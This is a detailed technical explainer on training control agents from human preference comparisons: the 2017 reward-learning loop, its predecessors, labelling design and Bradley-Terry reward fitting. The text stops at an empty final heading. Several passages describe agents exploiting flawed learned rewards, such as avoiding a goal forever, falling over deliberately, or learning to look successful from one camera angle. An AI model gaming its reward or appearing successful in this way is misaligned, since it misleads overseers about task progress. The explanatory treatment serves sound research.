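# Training control agents from human preferences: the loop of reward learning, policy optimisation and new comparisons

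## What the method does and how its parts fit together

Reinforcement learning from human preferences trains a control agent (a simulated robot, a game player, a robot arm) when nobody has written down a numerical goal. People watch pairs of short clips of the agent's behaviour and pick the better one. A neural network called the reward model learns from these choices to give preferred behaviour higher scores, and the agent learns to act in ways that score highly. As the agent's behaviour changes, people compare new clips, and the reward model learns from those choices too.

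### Agents, rewards and policies

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error. At each time step it receives an observation, such as a robot's joint angles or the last few frames of a game, and responds with an action, such as a torque for each joint or a joystick move. Ordinarily, the environment then returns a reward, a single number that is high when the agent does well. The policy is the function that picks an action based on the observation. In most recent work it is a neural network, trained by adjusting its weights.

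An agent that only chased the next reward would never back up to take a run at a hill. The training algorithm therefore maximises the return, which is the total reward over an episode, usually with later rewards counting for a little less:

$$r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots$$

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano et al., 2017), which brought preference learning to neural-network agents, used 0.99 for Atari games, so a reward 100 steps away counted for about 37% of its full value.

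This sum is the algorithm's only information about the task, so if the reward is slightly wrong, the agent will learn to do the slightly wrong thing well.

### Why people compare clips

A reward function has to be a formula over quantities that the agent's sensors measure. For plenty of tasks that anyone can recognise, nobody has such a formula. Christiano and colleagues give the examples of cleaning a table and scrambling an egg. A backflip is easier to pin down, and even there the formula is awkward. As a comparison for its own method, the company behind OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) published a hand-written reward for making Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, flip backwards:

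reward = backward roll × (1 + 0.3 × height + 0.1 × joint effort + 0.05 × backward slide)

"Joint effort" here means the motor commands multiplied by the joint speeds. Writing the formula took two hours. The robot did flip, but by OpenAI's own account a lot less elegantly than a robot trained from human comparisons. The formula has no term for elegance, and it is hard to see how to write one.

Grasping poses a further problem because the robot's sensors may not measure the relevant quantity at all. In *Programming by Feedback*, Akrour, Schoenauer and colleagues (2014) proposed teaching Nao, a humanoid robot with a camera but no touch sensors, to pick up a soft plastic glass. Designers would have had to compute a reward for a "firm but not crushing" grip from camera images, whereas a person watching can at least see the glass buckle.

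The agent could instead learn from demonstrations. In imitation learning it copies them, and in inverse reinforcement learning an algorithm infers a reward that would explain them. Both need someone who can perform the task with the agent's body. Knox and Stone (2009), in *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*, point out that some machines have more moving parts than any simple interface can control, and that tasks like helicopter flight require an expert demonstrator. In swarm robotics, as Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag (2011) observed in *Preference-Based Policy Learning*, the designer knows what the swarm as a whole should do but often not what any single robot should do. The designer then can't demonstrate the task, but can still tell which of two attempts came closer.

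The remaining option, having a person watch the agent and assign the reward at every step, would take too long. The Atari agents of 2017 trained for 50 million time steps, at 15 steps per second of play. Watching one agent learn one game would therefore take over 900 hours, or more than five months of full-time work. Instead, a person judges a tiny sample of the agent's play, and a model learns from those judgments to predict the reward for the rest.

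### The loop

Christiano and colleagues describe their system as three processes that run at the same time:

1. **Acting and learning.** The policy acts in the environment and produces trajectories, which are records of observations and actions. The reward model scores every step, and an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the policy to raise the predicted total.
2. **Asking.** A program cuts pairs of clips, each one to two seconds long, out of the trajectories and sends them to a labeller. Each pair is a query. The labeller picks the better clip, declares a tie or passes.
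3. **Refitting.** Supervised learning adjusts the reward model until the clips that people preferred tend to get the higher total score.

The agent produces trajectories, people compare them, and the reward model trains on their comparisons. The updated model then provides the rewards as the agent continues to act. The loop does not use the task's true reward, if there is one. Experimenters use that only to measure how well the agent did.

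The processes can also run one after another. *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* (2023) describes the same method as four repeated phases: collecting trajectories, eliciting preferences, inferring the reward and optimising the policy. The policy then trains against a fixed reward for a while, whereas the reward may change at any moment when the processes run simultaneously.

The policy is random at the start, so the first clips show a robot twitching on the floor, and labellers have to choose the more promising clip. Christiano and colleagues gathered a quarter of all comparisons for the robotics tasks at this stage, and the first 500 for each Atari game. On Atari they also fitted the reward model to those early comparisons before the policy began to learn, because a policy trained on an untrained reward model may learn bad behaviour that later training never corrects.

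In *Learning through human feedback*, DeepMind's blog post about the collaboration, Leike, Martic and Legg (2017) emphasise that the design separates learning the goal from learning the behaviour. This saves human time, since people only have to teach the goal. But the separation is incomplete. The current policy determines which clips people can compare, their comparisons determine the reward, and the reward determines the next policy. The reward model is therefore best informed about behaviour the agent has already shown, while training is meant to produce behaviour it has not shown yet, so people have to compare new clips as the policy changes. When the 2017 team collected all its comparisons at the start, some agents learned bizarre behaviour that scored poorly on the true reward.

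### Earlier versions

None of the three processes was new in 2017. One predecessor is TAMER ("Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement"), which Knox and Stone introduced in 2009. A trainer watches the agent live and presses one key for approval and another for disapproval. The agent fits a model to the key presses and always takes the action with the highest predicted approval. It does not add up future rewards, on the assumption that the trainer already considered the future when pressing the key. People react late, so when actions come quickly the algorithm spreads the credit for each key press over recent actions. In Mountain Car, a standard task where an underpowered car must rock its way out of a valley, it credited each key press to actions taken 0.2 to 0.6 seconds earlier.

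Nine people trained TAMER agents to play Tetris by giving them feedback, and by the third game the agents cleared about 66 lines on average. The best automatic methods at the time eventually cleared hundreds of thousands of lines, but had learned essentially nothing after 500 games. Agents trained on human feedback thus learned faster at first but levelled off at much lower scores. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a history and textbook of the field, counts TAMER among the first systems to resemble the modern method, because TAMER also learns a reward model from people and derives the policy from that model.

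The use of comparisons instead of scores came from a series of papers by Akrour and colleagues in France. In the 2011 version, a robot runs a candidate policy and an expert ranks the run against earlier ones. The algorithm summarises each run by the share of time the robot spent in each cluster of sensor and motor readings, and learns one weight per cluster so that the weighted sum reproduces the expert's ranking. It then searches for a policy with a higher sum, and the cycle repeats. A situation the robot has never visited has weight zero, so visiting it adds nothing to the sum. Akrour and colleagues therefore added a bonus for runs unlike the earlier ones.

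A year later, *APRIL* (Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag, 2012) had the algorithm choose the runs whose ranking would be most useful. A couple of dozen rankings were enough to learn a competent policy on Mountain Car and on a simulated cancer treatment problem. By 2014 the group had moved to the Nao robot, which learned to reach a target pose such as a raised hand. This took 10 interactions when the task had 13 possible states and 24 interactions when it had 20.

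In the 2014 paper by Akrour and colleagues, one experiment used a small grid world with a simulated user. The program kept an estimate of how reliable the user was. When the estimate was too pessimistic, the program learned more slowly and showed worse demonstrations, which were harder to rank, so the user made more mistakes. Label quality in this loop therefore depends partly on the learner, and not only on the people hired to give the labels.

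All of these systems required the expert to watch whole runs. Wilson, Fern and Tadepalli (2012), in *A Bayesian Approach for Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Queries*, used short snippets instead. These lasted 10 to 20 time steps in three of their four test problems and 300 in a bicycle simulation, where the time steps were so short that 300 covered only a few seconds of riding. Both snippets in a pair began from the same state, which made the comparison fair but required a simulator that could start from any state. Their algorithm kept a probability distribution over the policy the expert might have in mind and narrowed it with each answer, without fitting a reward. The expert was a program, so the experiments don't show how well the method would work with people.

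*SP3O* (2026) notes that many methods before 2017 relied on restrictive assumptions, such as discrete states and actions or a known model of how the environment responds, which rule them out for many modern problems. That seems fair. Akrour's group had worked with continuous tasks, but these had about four degrees of freedom and a reward linear in a set of features, and neither condition holds for a simulated ant or an Atari screen.

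### The 2017 experiment

Christiano and colleagues, a joint team from OpenAI and DeepMind, used the basic scheme of Akrour's group at a larger scale. They used neural networks for both the policy and the reward model, with no hand-made features. People compared clips of one to two seconds instead of whole runs. The team estimated that this gave them about a hundred times as many comparisons as the earlier work, while using less than ten times the human hours.

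"Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" tests the system on eight simulated robotics tasks and seven Atari games. All fifteen have a known reward, which the researchers hid from the agent. They blanked out the score on the Atari screens and stopped episodes from ending when a robot fell over, because the agent could learn from such an ending that falling matters. Most of the labellers were contractors who had read a sentence or two about each task. They took three to five seconds per answer on average, and the labelling for a task took between 30 minutes and 5 hours.

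| | Simulated robotics | Atari |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 8 | 7 |
| Human comparisons per task | 700 | 5,500 |
| Clip length | 1.5 seconds | 1.7 seconds |
| Result against training on the true reward | Nearly equal on all tasks, less stable | Mixed: better on Enduro, far behind on Qbert |

People saw less than 1% of the agents' interactions according to one version of the abstract, and about 0.1% according to the version in the conference proceedings. The higher figure is safer to quote for Atari, because 5,500 pairs of 25-step clips contain 275,000 steps, or 0.55% of 50 million.

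On the robotics tasks, agents trained with 700 human comparisons came close to what ordinary reinforcement learning achieved with the true reward, though learning was more erratic. On Ant, a four-legged walker, human comparisons clearly worked better than the same number of simulated ones. The instructions had told labellers to prefer an ant that stood upright, and this guided learning better than the official reward's bonus for staying upright. However, the tests favoured the method. The true rewards were simple functions of positions and speeds, and the team had removed the penalties for large torques because labellers cannot see torques.

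Atari games were harder. In the racing game Enduro, an agent exploring at random seldom overtakes another car, so it seldom earns a reward. Labellers gave credit for any progress towards passing a car, and the agent trained on their preferences beat the one trained on the game's score. On BeamRider and Pong, 3,300 comparisons from a simulated teacher (a program that answers from the true reward) were enough to match or nearly match ordinary training. On Qbert, the agent trained with human labels never learned to beat the first level, and the team suspected that short clips of the game are confusing to watch.

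Accounts differ on how far the method fell short on Breakout. Leike and colleagues wrote that on "a couple of games like Qbert and Breakout it failed to work at all". The paper reports that with simulated labels the Breakout agent improved substantially, to a score of 20, or 50 with enough labels, but never matched ordinary training. The paper's account is the better guide to what happened with simulated labels because it gives scores.

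One weakness of the experimental design is that each result with human labels comes from a single run, while the curves for simulated labels and ordinary training average three to five runs each. Reinforcement learning results vary a good deal between runs, so a small gap between a human-label curve and the others is weak evidence of a real difference. The failure on Qbert and the success on Enduro are large enough to take more seriously.

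The team then trained behaviours that had no predefined reward function. After 900 comparisons, made in under an hour, Hopper could do repeated backflips, landing upright each time. According to OpenAI, the policy gathered about 70 hours of simulated experience in the background. Another 800 comparisons taught Half-Cheetah, a two-legged runner, to move forward on one leg, and about 1,300 taught an Enduro agent to drive level with other cars instead of passing them, although changes of background confused it. The researchers labelled these comparisons themselves, and their evidence of success is video, because there was no true reward to measure. Anyone who uses the method for its intended purpose has the same limitation.

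Training one Atari agent cost about $25 in computing at the time, and 5,000 labels cost roughly $36 at the US minimum wage. Because these costs were already similar, Christiano and colleagues argued that further savings on labels would bring diminishing returns. In robotics, however, *Residual Reward Models* (2025) still treats human feedback as the bottleneck in preference-based learning. *PAWS* (2026) tests another method on simulated manipulation and locomotion, again aiming to avoid hand-designed rewards.

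## Showing people clips and recording their choices

A labeller's answer depends on the instructions, on the length of the clips and on the buttons the screen offers. Whoever runs the loop has to settle these before the first query goes out. The procedure itself is short:

1. Write down what counts as better behaviour in this task, and what decides a close call.
2. Cut clips of equal length from the agent's trajectories and pair them up.
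3. Show each pair as video and offer four answers: left, right, tie and can't tell.
4. Store the answer with the observations and actions from both clips. The reward model trains on those records, which in robotics tasks hold joint positions and speeds rather than the video the labeller watched.

### Writing the instructions

When nobody can write a reward function, the labelling instructions are the closest thing the project has to a definition of the task. Christiano and colleagues published the instructions they gave their contractors. For Hopper, the first priority is that the robot's centre, meaning the joint closest to its pointed end, moves to the right. Moving left is worse than not moving at all. If two clips are about equal in this respect, the one with the higher centre is better. The instructions have to specify the direction because someone who had never seen the simulator would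 not know which way counts as forward.

For Ant the priorities are reversed. Labellers should first prefer an ant that is standing upright or, failing that, one with a high centre. Speed to the right only breaks ties between two ants that are both upright or both fallen. A labeller who follows this rule prefers an ant standing still to one sliding quickly on its back, even though the task is nominally walking. The rule happened to help the ant learn, but another team could easily have put speed first, and labellers would then have judged the same clips differently.

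Labellers had two sets of instructions for Enduro. In the ordinary game, they were to favour passing as many cars as possible and not being overtaken. For the agent that had to drive level with traffic, they were to mark down both passing and being overtaken. Under the second set, having no cars around was also fine, so a team that wanted the agent to seek out traffic would have had to add that to the instructions.

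Instructions also have to cover how to weigh one moment of a clip against another. In Reacher, where a robot arm should keep its tip near a target, labellers had to judge a clip where the tip is near for a while and then far for a while as worse than one where it stays at a medium distance throughout. Without that instruction, they could reasonably have chosen either clip.

Labellers on all tasks were told to "select the one in which better things happen" and to "only decide on events you actually witness in the clip." Atari labellers were to ignore how many lives the agent had left and which level it had reached. If the agent was already dead when the clip began, they were to treat its play as average, but if they saw it die, they were to count that as definitely bad. Judging only visible events makes sense because the reward model learns from each choice using only the steps in the two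 clips. If a labeller gives credit for something that happened earlier, the model will attach that credit to whatever was on screen.

People may find the instruction hard to follow because they have expectations about what happens next. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (2025) gives an example with a risky action and a safe one. A labeller who is wrong about what the agent can do may prefer the clip with the risky action when the safe one is better for that agent. Some looking ahead is useful, though, as the credit for closing in on other cars in Enduro showed. The instruction is best understood as excluding the past and the imagined future but allowing credit for visible progress.

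The wording of the question can change which clip people choose. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) used a simple delivery game in which a vehicle loses a point per move, gains one per coin and gains 50 at its destination. Participants learned the rules and then compared pairs of short paths. One group was asked "Which path do you prefer?" A second group was asked "Which path has better immediate outcomes?", and its choices shifted significantly towards the path that had collected more points. A third group was asked which path showed better decision-making, and its choices shifted slightly, but not significantly, towards the path closer to the best possible play. The second and third questions favour different paths when one path picks up coins and the other heads for a destination it has not yet reached.

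The evidence is modest, with nine people per group and small effects, but changing a question takes no extra work. The 2017 wording about better things happening resembles the question about immediate outcomes, so it suits a reward model that adds up scores over the clip.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also used worked examples and practice to teach people to apply one standard or the other. Training in either standard had a clear effect. When participants moved to a new game, only those who had learned to add up points kept using their standard. Those who had learned the harder standard reported more trouble staying focused. Christiano and colleagues gave their Atari contractors less preparation, having them play the game for five minutes before judging any clips.

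### Choosing the clip length

The 2017 robotics clips covered 15 to 60 time steps, depending on the task. Christiano and colleagues found that longer clips helped the reward model more per clip but less per frame. With very short clips, people needed a while to understand the situation. Beyond a certain length, the time per answer grew roughly in proportion to clip length, and the team aimed for the shortest clips in that range.

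Below a certain clip length, trimming further saves the labeller almost no time and discards information. Above it, labelling time grows in proportion to clip length, and each added frame is less useful than the ones before. The right length will differ between tasks, but anyone can look for it by timing a few dozen answers at each of several lengths.

Comparing single steps works badly. On the robotics tasks, Christiano and colleagues would have needed significantly more comparisons to get the same results from single frames. Lee, Smith and Abbeel (2021) similarly found that a simulated four-legged walker learned more from longer segments than from single steps when trained with *PEBBLE*, a later version of the method that reuses the agent's stored experience. A simulated teacher gave the answers in both tests, and a program doesn't need time to work out what a clip shows, so the advantage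 of longer clips must come at least partly from the information in the labels. People also need context to judge a clip, so longer clips probably help more when people give the answers.

Short clips are unsuitable for tasks with stages. If one clip shows a robot laying down a plate and the other shows it fetching a cup, neither is better in any useful sense. Torne, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Freeform Preference Learning for Robotic Manipulation*, therefore showed labellers two complete attempts side by side. But whole attempts differ in several ways at once. In a toast-serving task, one attempt might unhygienically use the gripper's fingers instead of the spatula, while the other uses the spatula but drops the toast.

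Torne and colleagues' solution was to ask for a separate choice on each criterion, such as speed, hygiene or quality of plating. On the toast task, the labellers chose the criteria themselves and gave over 1,477 labels, under 41 different names, to 295 pairs. On four tasks with a real robot arm, the resulting policies beat the next best method by an average of 38 percentage points. Part of this gain comes from the training method, which gave the policy a separate score for each criterion. In a simulated sorting task, the full method succeeded 84% of the time, against 79% with the same number of single overall labels. When the researchers averaged the separate scores into one and used a different training method, success fell to 18%. Collecting labels by criterion therefore doesn't guarantee a better agent if they are then merged.

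### Recording the answers

Labellers in 2017 used the four arrow keys to record their choices. Christiano and colleagues stored each answer as two weights, one for each clip, that add up to one.

| Answer | When to give it | What goes into the training data |
|---|---|---|
| Left or right | Better things happen in that clip | Weight 1 for the chosen clip, 0 for the other |
| Tie | Both clips look about the same | Weight ½ for each clip |
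| Can't tell | The clip is confusing or hard to evaluate | Nothing |

A tie trains the reward model on the judgement that the two clips should have similar total rewards. In Atari games with rare rewards, the simulated teacher often declared a tie because both clips had scored zero. Christiano and colleagues still found ties informative as long as they were not too common. A "can't tell" answer is different from a tie, and they asked Atari labellers to give it only when they were really confused. In the pendulum task, they expected many ties, when the pendulum had fallen in both clips, and many "can't tell" answers, when it had swung off the screen.

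Later projects handle ties and unanswerable comparisons differently. Torne and colleagues let labellers mark two attempts as equivalent on a criterion and then dropped the label. *CLARIFY* (Mu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) uses a single "cannot compare" answer for clips that are too similar, which Christiano and colleagues would have recorded as ties. It leaves these answers out of reward learning but uses them to predict which future pairs people will find easy to tell apart. Kadokawa, Frey and colleagues (2025) take a similar approach with four-legged robots in *DAPPER*, and point out that people also get stuck when two clips look quite different but are equally good or equally bad. A "cannot compare" answer is therefore useful for learning which queries people can answer, even if it doesn't provide information about the reward. It makes sense to log all four answers as given and decide later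 which ones to train on.

Some studies discourage ties. In the human experiment in *Residual Reward Models*, five volunteers could press the space bar for a tie but were asked to avoid it. To help with close calls, the screen displayed each clip's true return. The paper argues that the volunteers did not simply follow this number, because most of them preferred the clip with the lower return in comparisons like the one it illustrates. The delivery-game experiments give reason to doubt this, because when Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues displayed each path's total points without telling anyone to use them, choices moved significantly towards the higher total. Displaying the true return probably makes labels cleaner than they would be in a real project, where no such number exists.

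### Comparisons or scores

A labeller could also score each clip out of ten, which would carry more information than a choice between two clips if the scores were reliable. Christiano and colleagues found that people gave consistent comparisons much more easily than consistent scores, especially in the robotics tasks. Lee and colleagues also consider it hard for people to score behaviour reliably.

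Christiano and colleagues also tested training the reward model on scores instead of comparisons. A program supplied the exact total reward of each clip, and the model learned to predict that number. In the robotics tasks, comparisons worked much better, probably because the rewards varied greatly in size. That variation makes the total hard to predict, while a comparison only requires getting the order right. The Atari tasks avoided this problem because the team had reduced the rewards to little more than their sign. Results there differed a lot from game to game, and neither method was consistently better.

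The scores came from a program, so they had none of the inconsistency of human scores. This makes the robotics result stronger, because comparisons worked better even than scores without human error. The Atari result is weaker evidence for scores than it seems, since scores from people would have been noisier. The test used no human scores, so the claim that people find scoring harder rests on the team's experience.

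Graded answers such as "much better" and "slightly better" fall between the two formats. *Preference Learning with Response Time* (2025) warns that ratings and confidence scores add to the labeller's effort and complicate the interface. It proposes using the time each choice takes as an extra signal, which can be logged with no extra work for the labeller.

### What labelling costs

Christiano and colleagues compared $36 of labour with $25 of computing. The labour figure assumes 5,000 Atari labels in five hours at the US minimum wage, or 3.6 seconds per label. These are 2017 prices, and labelling this quickly depends on short clips and simple questions. In *Contrastive Learning from Exploratory Actions* (2025), 25 people designing signals for a robot took an average of 27 seconds per query. At that speed, 5,000 answers would take about 37 hours and cost about $270 at the same wage.

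Asking several questions about each pair spreads the viewing time over more labels. Torne and colleagues collected each label about 1.85 times faster this way. At that rate, a pair with five labels, as in the toast task, would take roughly 2.7 times as long as a pair with one.

Answering preference queries takes little physical effort. *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026) compared questionnaire scores from 12 people who did this with those from 12 others who had guided a robot arm by hand in an earlier study. Average physical demand was 3.8 for the queries and 31.7 for the hand-guiding. The study found no evidence that the queries took more mental effort, but with groups this small it could have missed a moderate difference.

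Scheduling is a less obvious difficulty, because the agent keeps training while people label and their answers have to arrive at a suitable pace. The 2017 contractors signed up for time slots, and when one departed from the usual schedule, Hopper's progress became irregular. Christiano and colleagues suspected that uneven labelling also hurt the Atari agents, because many labels then covered a narrow range of situations.

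### How reliable the answers are

Human labels were usually somewhat less useful than labels from a simulated teacher. In the 2017 robotics tasks, a human label was between half as useful and equally useful, except on Ant, where it was more useful. On Atari, 5,500 human comparisons often worked about as well as 3,300 simulated ones. Christiano and colleagues attributed the difference to the uneven pace of labelling, mistakes, and inconsistency between contractors working on the same run.

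People make most of their mistakes on pairs of clips with similar true returns. When Mu and colleagues showed people clips with larger differences in true return, they answered more of the queries and agreed with the true return more often, so the choice of pairs affects how reliable a labeller appears. On a simulated two-legged walker, people answered 53% of the queries that an existing method selected and agreed with the true return on 67% of those. With pairs selected to be easy to tell apart, the figures were 63% and 87%. The exact percentages may not carry over to other projects, because they come from one task and three runs per method, with 100 pieces of human feedback per run.

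The display also affects people's choices. In *The Impact of VR and 2D Interfaces on Human Feedback*, de Heuvel, Marta and colleagues (2025) had 31 people judge how a wheeled robot drove past a bystander. Everyone saw the same 25 pairs in virtual reality, in a video from above and in a video from the bystander's position. Between any two displays, people gave the same answer only 67% to 69% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. When their answers differed, they tended to favour shorter, straighter paths on the flat screen and more distance from the bystander in virtual reality. The policy trained on the virtual-reality answers kept an average of 1.33 metres from the bystander at the closest point, compared with 1.20 metres for the policy trained on answers to the video from above.

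De Heuvel and colleagues did not show anyone the same pair twice in the same display, and they allowed no ties, so some of this disagreement must be ordinary wavering rather than an effect of the display. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a study of language models, ten people judged the same pairs of written answers again after three days. They preferred the same answer in 74% of the cases where they had first called it "much better" and in 59% of those where they had called it "slightly better". Judging text is a different task, but these figures suggest that the display may explain only a small part of the disagreement about the robot. It is still sensible to keep to one display throughout a project, and the view should show whatever the task depends on, since a policy can learn to look successful from a single camera angle.

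People agree more when the question is more specific. Annotators for *RoboFailAtlas* (2026), a collection of failed robot attempts, reached 92.5% agreement on what had gone wrong. They weren't asked which attempt they liked better, so the figure doesn't measure agreement on preferences, but it is consistent with the advice to spell out criteria and tie-breakers.

Whether such error rates are tolerable depends on the reward model. According to *Similarity as Reward Alignment* (2025), the standard way of fitting one deteriorates once more than 10% of the labels are wrong. The paper puts realistic disagreement between labellers at around 25%, a figure that comes from work on language models. Disagreement and error are different quantities, though. If each answer is wrong with probability *e*, independently of the others, two answers to the same query will differ with probability

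$$2e(1-e)$$

Disagreement of 25% then corresponds to an error rate of about 15%, and the 32% in the robot study to about 20%. An error rate below 10% would require repeated answers to match more than 82% of the time. The formula treats all pairs as equally hard, whereas real mistakes cluster in close pairs, where a wrong label does less damage. It also misses mistakes that a labeller makes consistently. A project can still roughly estimate its own error rate by showing labellers a few dozen old pairs again, with left and right swapped, and counting how often the preferred clip changes.

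## Fitting a reward model to the comparisons

Training the policy requires a reward at every step, but each label records only which of two clips a person preferred. Inferring rewards from these labels takes an assumption about how people choose. Almost every project assumes that people tend to prefer the clip with the higher total reward, and that they do so more reliably when the difference in total reward is larger.

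### The Bradley-Terry model

In 1952 Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published a formula for ranking things from pairwise comparisons. Christiano and colleagues applied it to clips. For clips A and B,

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{R(A)}}{e^{R(A)} + e^{R(B)}}, \qquad R(A) = \sum_t \hat r(o_t, a_t)$$

P(A ≻ B) is the predicted probability that the labeller prefers A. The function r̂ is the reward model, which takes the observation o and the action a at time step t and returns a score. R(A) is the sum of these scores over clip A, and R(B) is the same sum for clip B. Dividing top and bottom by the top term shows that only the gap between the two sums matters:

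$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(R(A) - R(B))}}$$

Chess ratings work the same way: the difference between two players' Elo ratings gives the odds of a win. The rewards in each clip are summed without a discount, so a stumble counts equally at the start and end.

Training adjusts the network's weights to minimise the cross-entropy loss, which is high when the model gave a low probability to the choice that the labeller made:

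$$\text{loss} = -\sum_{(A,B)} \big[\mu_A \ln P(A \succ B) + \mu_B \ln P(B \succ A)\big]$$

The sum runs over all stored comparisons. The weights μ, which come from the labelling screen, are 1 and 0 for a clear choice and ½ each for a tie.

Suppose the scores in clip A add up to 2.0 and those in clip B to 1.2. The gap is 0.8, so the model predicts that the labeller will choose A with probability 0.69. The loss is −ln 0.69 = 0.37 if the labeller chooses A and −ln 0.31 = 1.17 if they choose B. Training changes the scores to make the recorded choice more likely. It pushes up the score of every step in the chosen clip equally, because the label doesn't show which moment the person liked. The network can learn this only because similar steps appear in many other clips, and it may instead reward a feature that merely accompanied the good behaviour.

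Christiano and colleagues made one change to the formula. They assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time, however obvious the right answer is:

$$P' = 0.9\,P + 0.05$$

In the example, this lowers the probability from 0.69 to 0.67. The change matters more when a label strongly contradicts the model. If the rejected clip scored 10 points higher than the chosen one, the plain formula gives a loss of 10 and a strong push to revise the scores. With the adjustment, the loss can't exceed 3.0 and the push almost disappears, so a single accidental label has little effect. Half of all random answers are right by luck, so the adjustment allows for about 5% mistakes on easy pairs. In the experiments in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (Ibarz, Leike and colleagues, 2018), human labellers made mistakes 5% to 10% of the time.

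The loss is hard to interpret on its own, because each tie has a loss of at least ln 2, or 0.693, even when the model predicts it perfectly. Games with rare rewards produce many ties, so their minimum loss is high. On Enduro, Ibarz and colleagues found a loss more than four times the minimum, yet the agent played well. The simulated teacher had been choosing between nearly identical clips that differed by a single point. The reward model missed those differences but learned the important events, such as crashes.

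The formula and loss have lasted. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *PrefO2O*, use both to transfer preferences between robot tasks.

### What comparisons leave undetermined

Adding 5 to the score of every step raises the total for any 25-step clip by 125, so the gap between two such clips stays the same, and so does the model's prediction of which one will be preferred. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) make the general point in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback: A Statistical Perspective* that pairwise data can identify only differences in reward, so anyone fitting a model has to set the absolute level by convention.

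If all episodes have the same length, the constant is harmless, because it raises every policy's return by the same amount. If episodes can end early, it can change which policy is best. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, give the example of a grid world where the agent loses a point per step until it reaches a goal. If the goal is five steps away, the direct route scores −5 and a hundred steps of wandering score −100. With 2 added to every step, the direct route scores +5 and the wandering +100, so the best policy is to avoid the goal forever. Both reward functions fit comparisons between clips of equal length equally well.

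The same arithmetic applies to a walking robot whose episode ends when it falls. Staying up increases its total reward if every step scores above zero, but if every step scores below zero, the robot does best by falling over at once.

This happened to Knox and colleagues with real labels. Their participants compared three-step clips from the delivery game, where an episode ends at the destination or in a collision with a sheep. A reward model fitted to 1,437 of these comparisons produced a policy that scored −12.7, on a scale where random moves score 0 and perfect play scores 1. They solved the problem by adding pairs in which clips ended early, at different times, and setting the reward after the end to zero. The same kind of model then produced a near-optimal policy. This solution assumes that people place no value on the time after an episode ends, which Knox and colleagues doubt is always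 true.

Christiano and colleagues avoided the problem in their 2017 experiments by removing early endings. They did this to stop the endings from revealing the task, but it also made the constant harmless. Knox and colleagues suspect that this partly explains why the practice is so common. But removing early endings can also cause problems. In Seaquest, a submarine has to surface for air. When Ibarz and colleagues replaced the end of the game with a small penalty, the agent never learned to resurface, because the extra time it could spend shooting enemies outweighed the penalty.

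The comparisons carry some information about the scale of the reward, since doubling every score in the worked example widens the gap to 1.6 and raises the probability from 0.69 to 0.83. This scale reflects how consistently the labeller chooses, so a steadier labeller with the same goals would produce a model with larger rewards. With a simulated teacher that never makes mistakes, larger scores always fit better once the model has every pair in the right order, and only regularisation stops them from growing.

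Even perfectly consistent labels don't show how much better one outcome is than another. Knox and colleagues illustrate this with a choice between a safe action worth 0 and a gamble with equal chances of winning and losing, where losing is worth −10. The gamble is worth taking if winning is worth 11, but not if it is worth 9. Someone who always prefers the better outcome ranks win, safe and lose in the same order in both cases. Ibarz and colleagues had the same problem on Atari, where comparing rewards of 10 and 11 produces the same label as comparing 10 and 100. The model can learn the size of the difference only if it happens to see pairs that link the two rewards through others in between.

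The offset and scale of the reward model's output are partly arbitrary, so both Atari teams normalised the output before training the policy on it. Christiano and colleagues shifted it to a mean of zero and set its standard deviation to 1 for robotics and 0.05 for Atari. Ibarz and colleagues also used 0.05, which they chose by trial, and renormalised the output every 100,000 agent steps. They say this setting is important for stability because deep reinforcement learning is very sensitive to the size of rewards.

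Setting the mean reward to zero also fixes the undetermined constant, but the labels provide no basis for that value. If episodes can end early, whether the agent gains or loses reward by surviving would then depend on which clips happened to go into the average. Anyone who keeps early endings should therefore check whether rewards in uneventful steps are positive or negative before training a policy on those rewards.

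### Guarding against overfitting

The 2017 reward model for robotics had two layers of 64 units, with over 4,000 weights between those layers alone, and was trained on 700 human comparisons. A network that size can memorise so few labels, so Christiano and colleagues took several precautions against overfitting.

They trained an ensemble of three networks, each on its own training set drawn at random with replacement from the stored comparisons. They normalised each network's output before averaging the three, so that the network with the largest scale would not dominate the average. Averaging cancels some of the errors specific to each network. The disagreement between networks gives a rough measure of uncertainty, which can be used to choose queries and make the policy cautious, as later sections describe. *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics* (2026) still uses ensembles of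 three small networks to stabilise its rewards when labels are scarce, though it trains them on good-or-bad labels rather than comparisons.

Ensembles are not essential. Ibarz and colleagues dropped theirs because it slowed down the updates, and using its uncertainty estimates to choose queries worked no better than choosing them at random.

For each network, the team also held out a fraction 1/e of the data, about 37%, as a validation set. The papers don't explain the number, but a random draw with replacement misses this share of the comparisons on average, so validating each network in an ensemble on the comparisons its draw missed withholds almost no extra data from training. Ibarz and colleagues kept the fraction after dropping the ensemble, so their single network could not train on about 2,500 of their 6,800 labels. A smaller validation set would probably have worked better.

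Christiano and colleagues used the held-out comparisons to tune the strength of L2 regularisation, a penalty on large weights, so that validation loss stayed between 1.1 and 1.5 times training loss. In Ibarz and colleagues' version, the penalty grows by 0.1% per learning step while this ratio is above 1.5 and shrinks at the same rate while it is below 1.1. A ratio above 1.5 suggests that the network is memorising individual answers, while a ratio close to 1 suggests that the penalty is too strong and the network could learn more from its data. If the ratio stays high even as the penalty rises, the project probably needs more labels. A ratio in the right range shows only that the model predicts similar comparisons about as well as the ones it trained on. The model may still be wrong about behaviour that the policy hasn't tried yet.

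Ibarz and colleagues added noise to the input images and penalised large predicted rewards. Many later systems instead end the network with a tanh function, which keeps each step's score between −1 and 1. *RIME* (Cheng, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) describes this as typical. The bound limits how much the policy can gain from a single step with a badly wrong score, but also how much a rare success can count. For one step to outweigh 50 steps of ordinary progress, those 50 would have to average below 0.02.

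### Regret instead of summed reward

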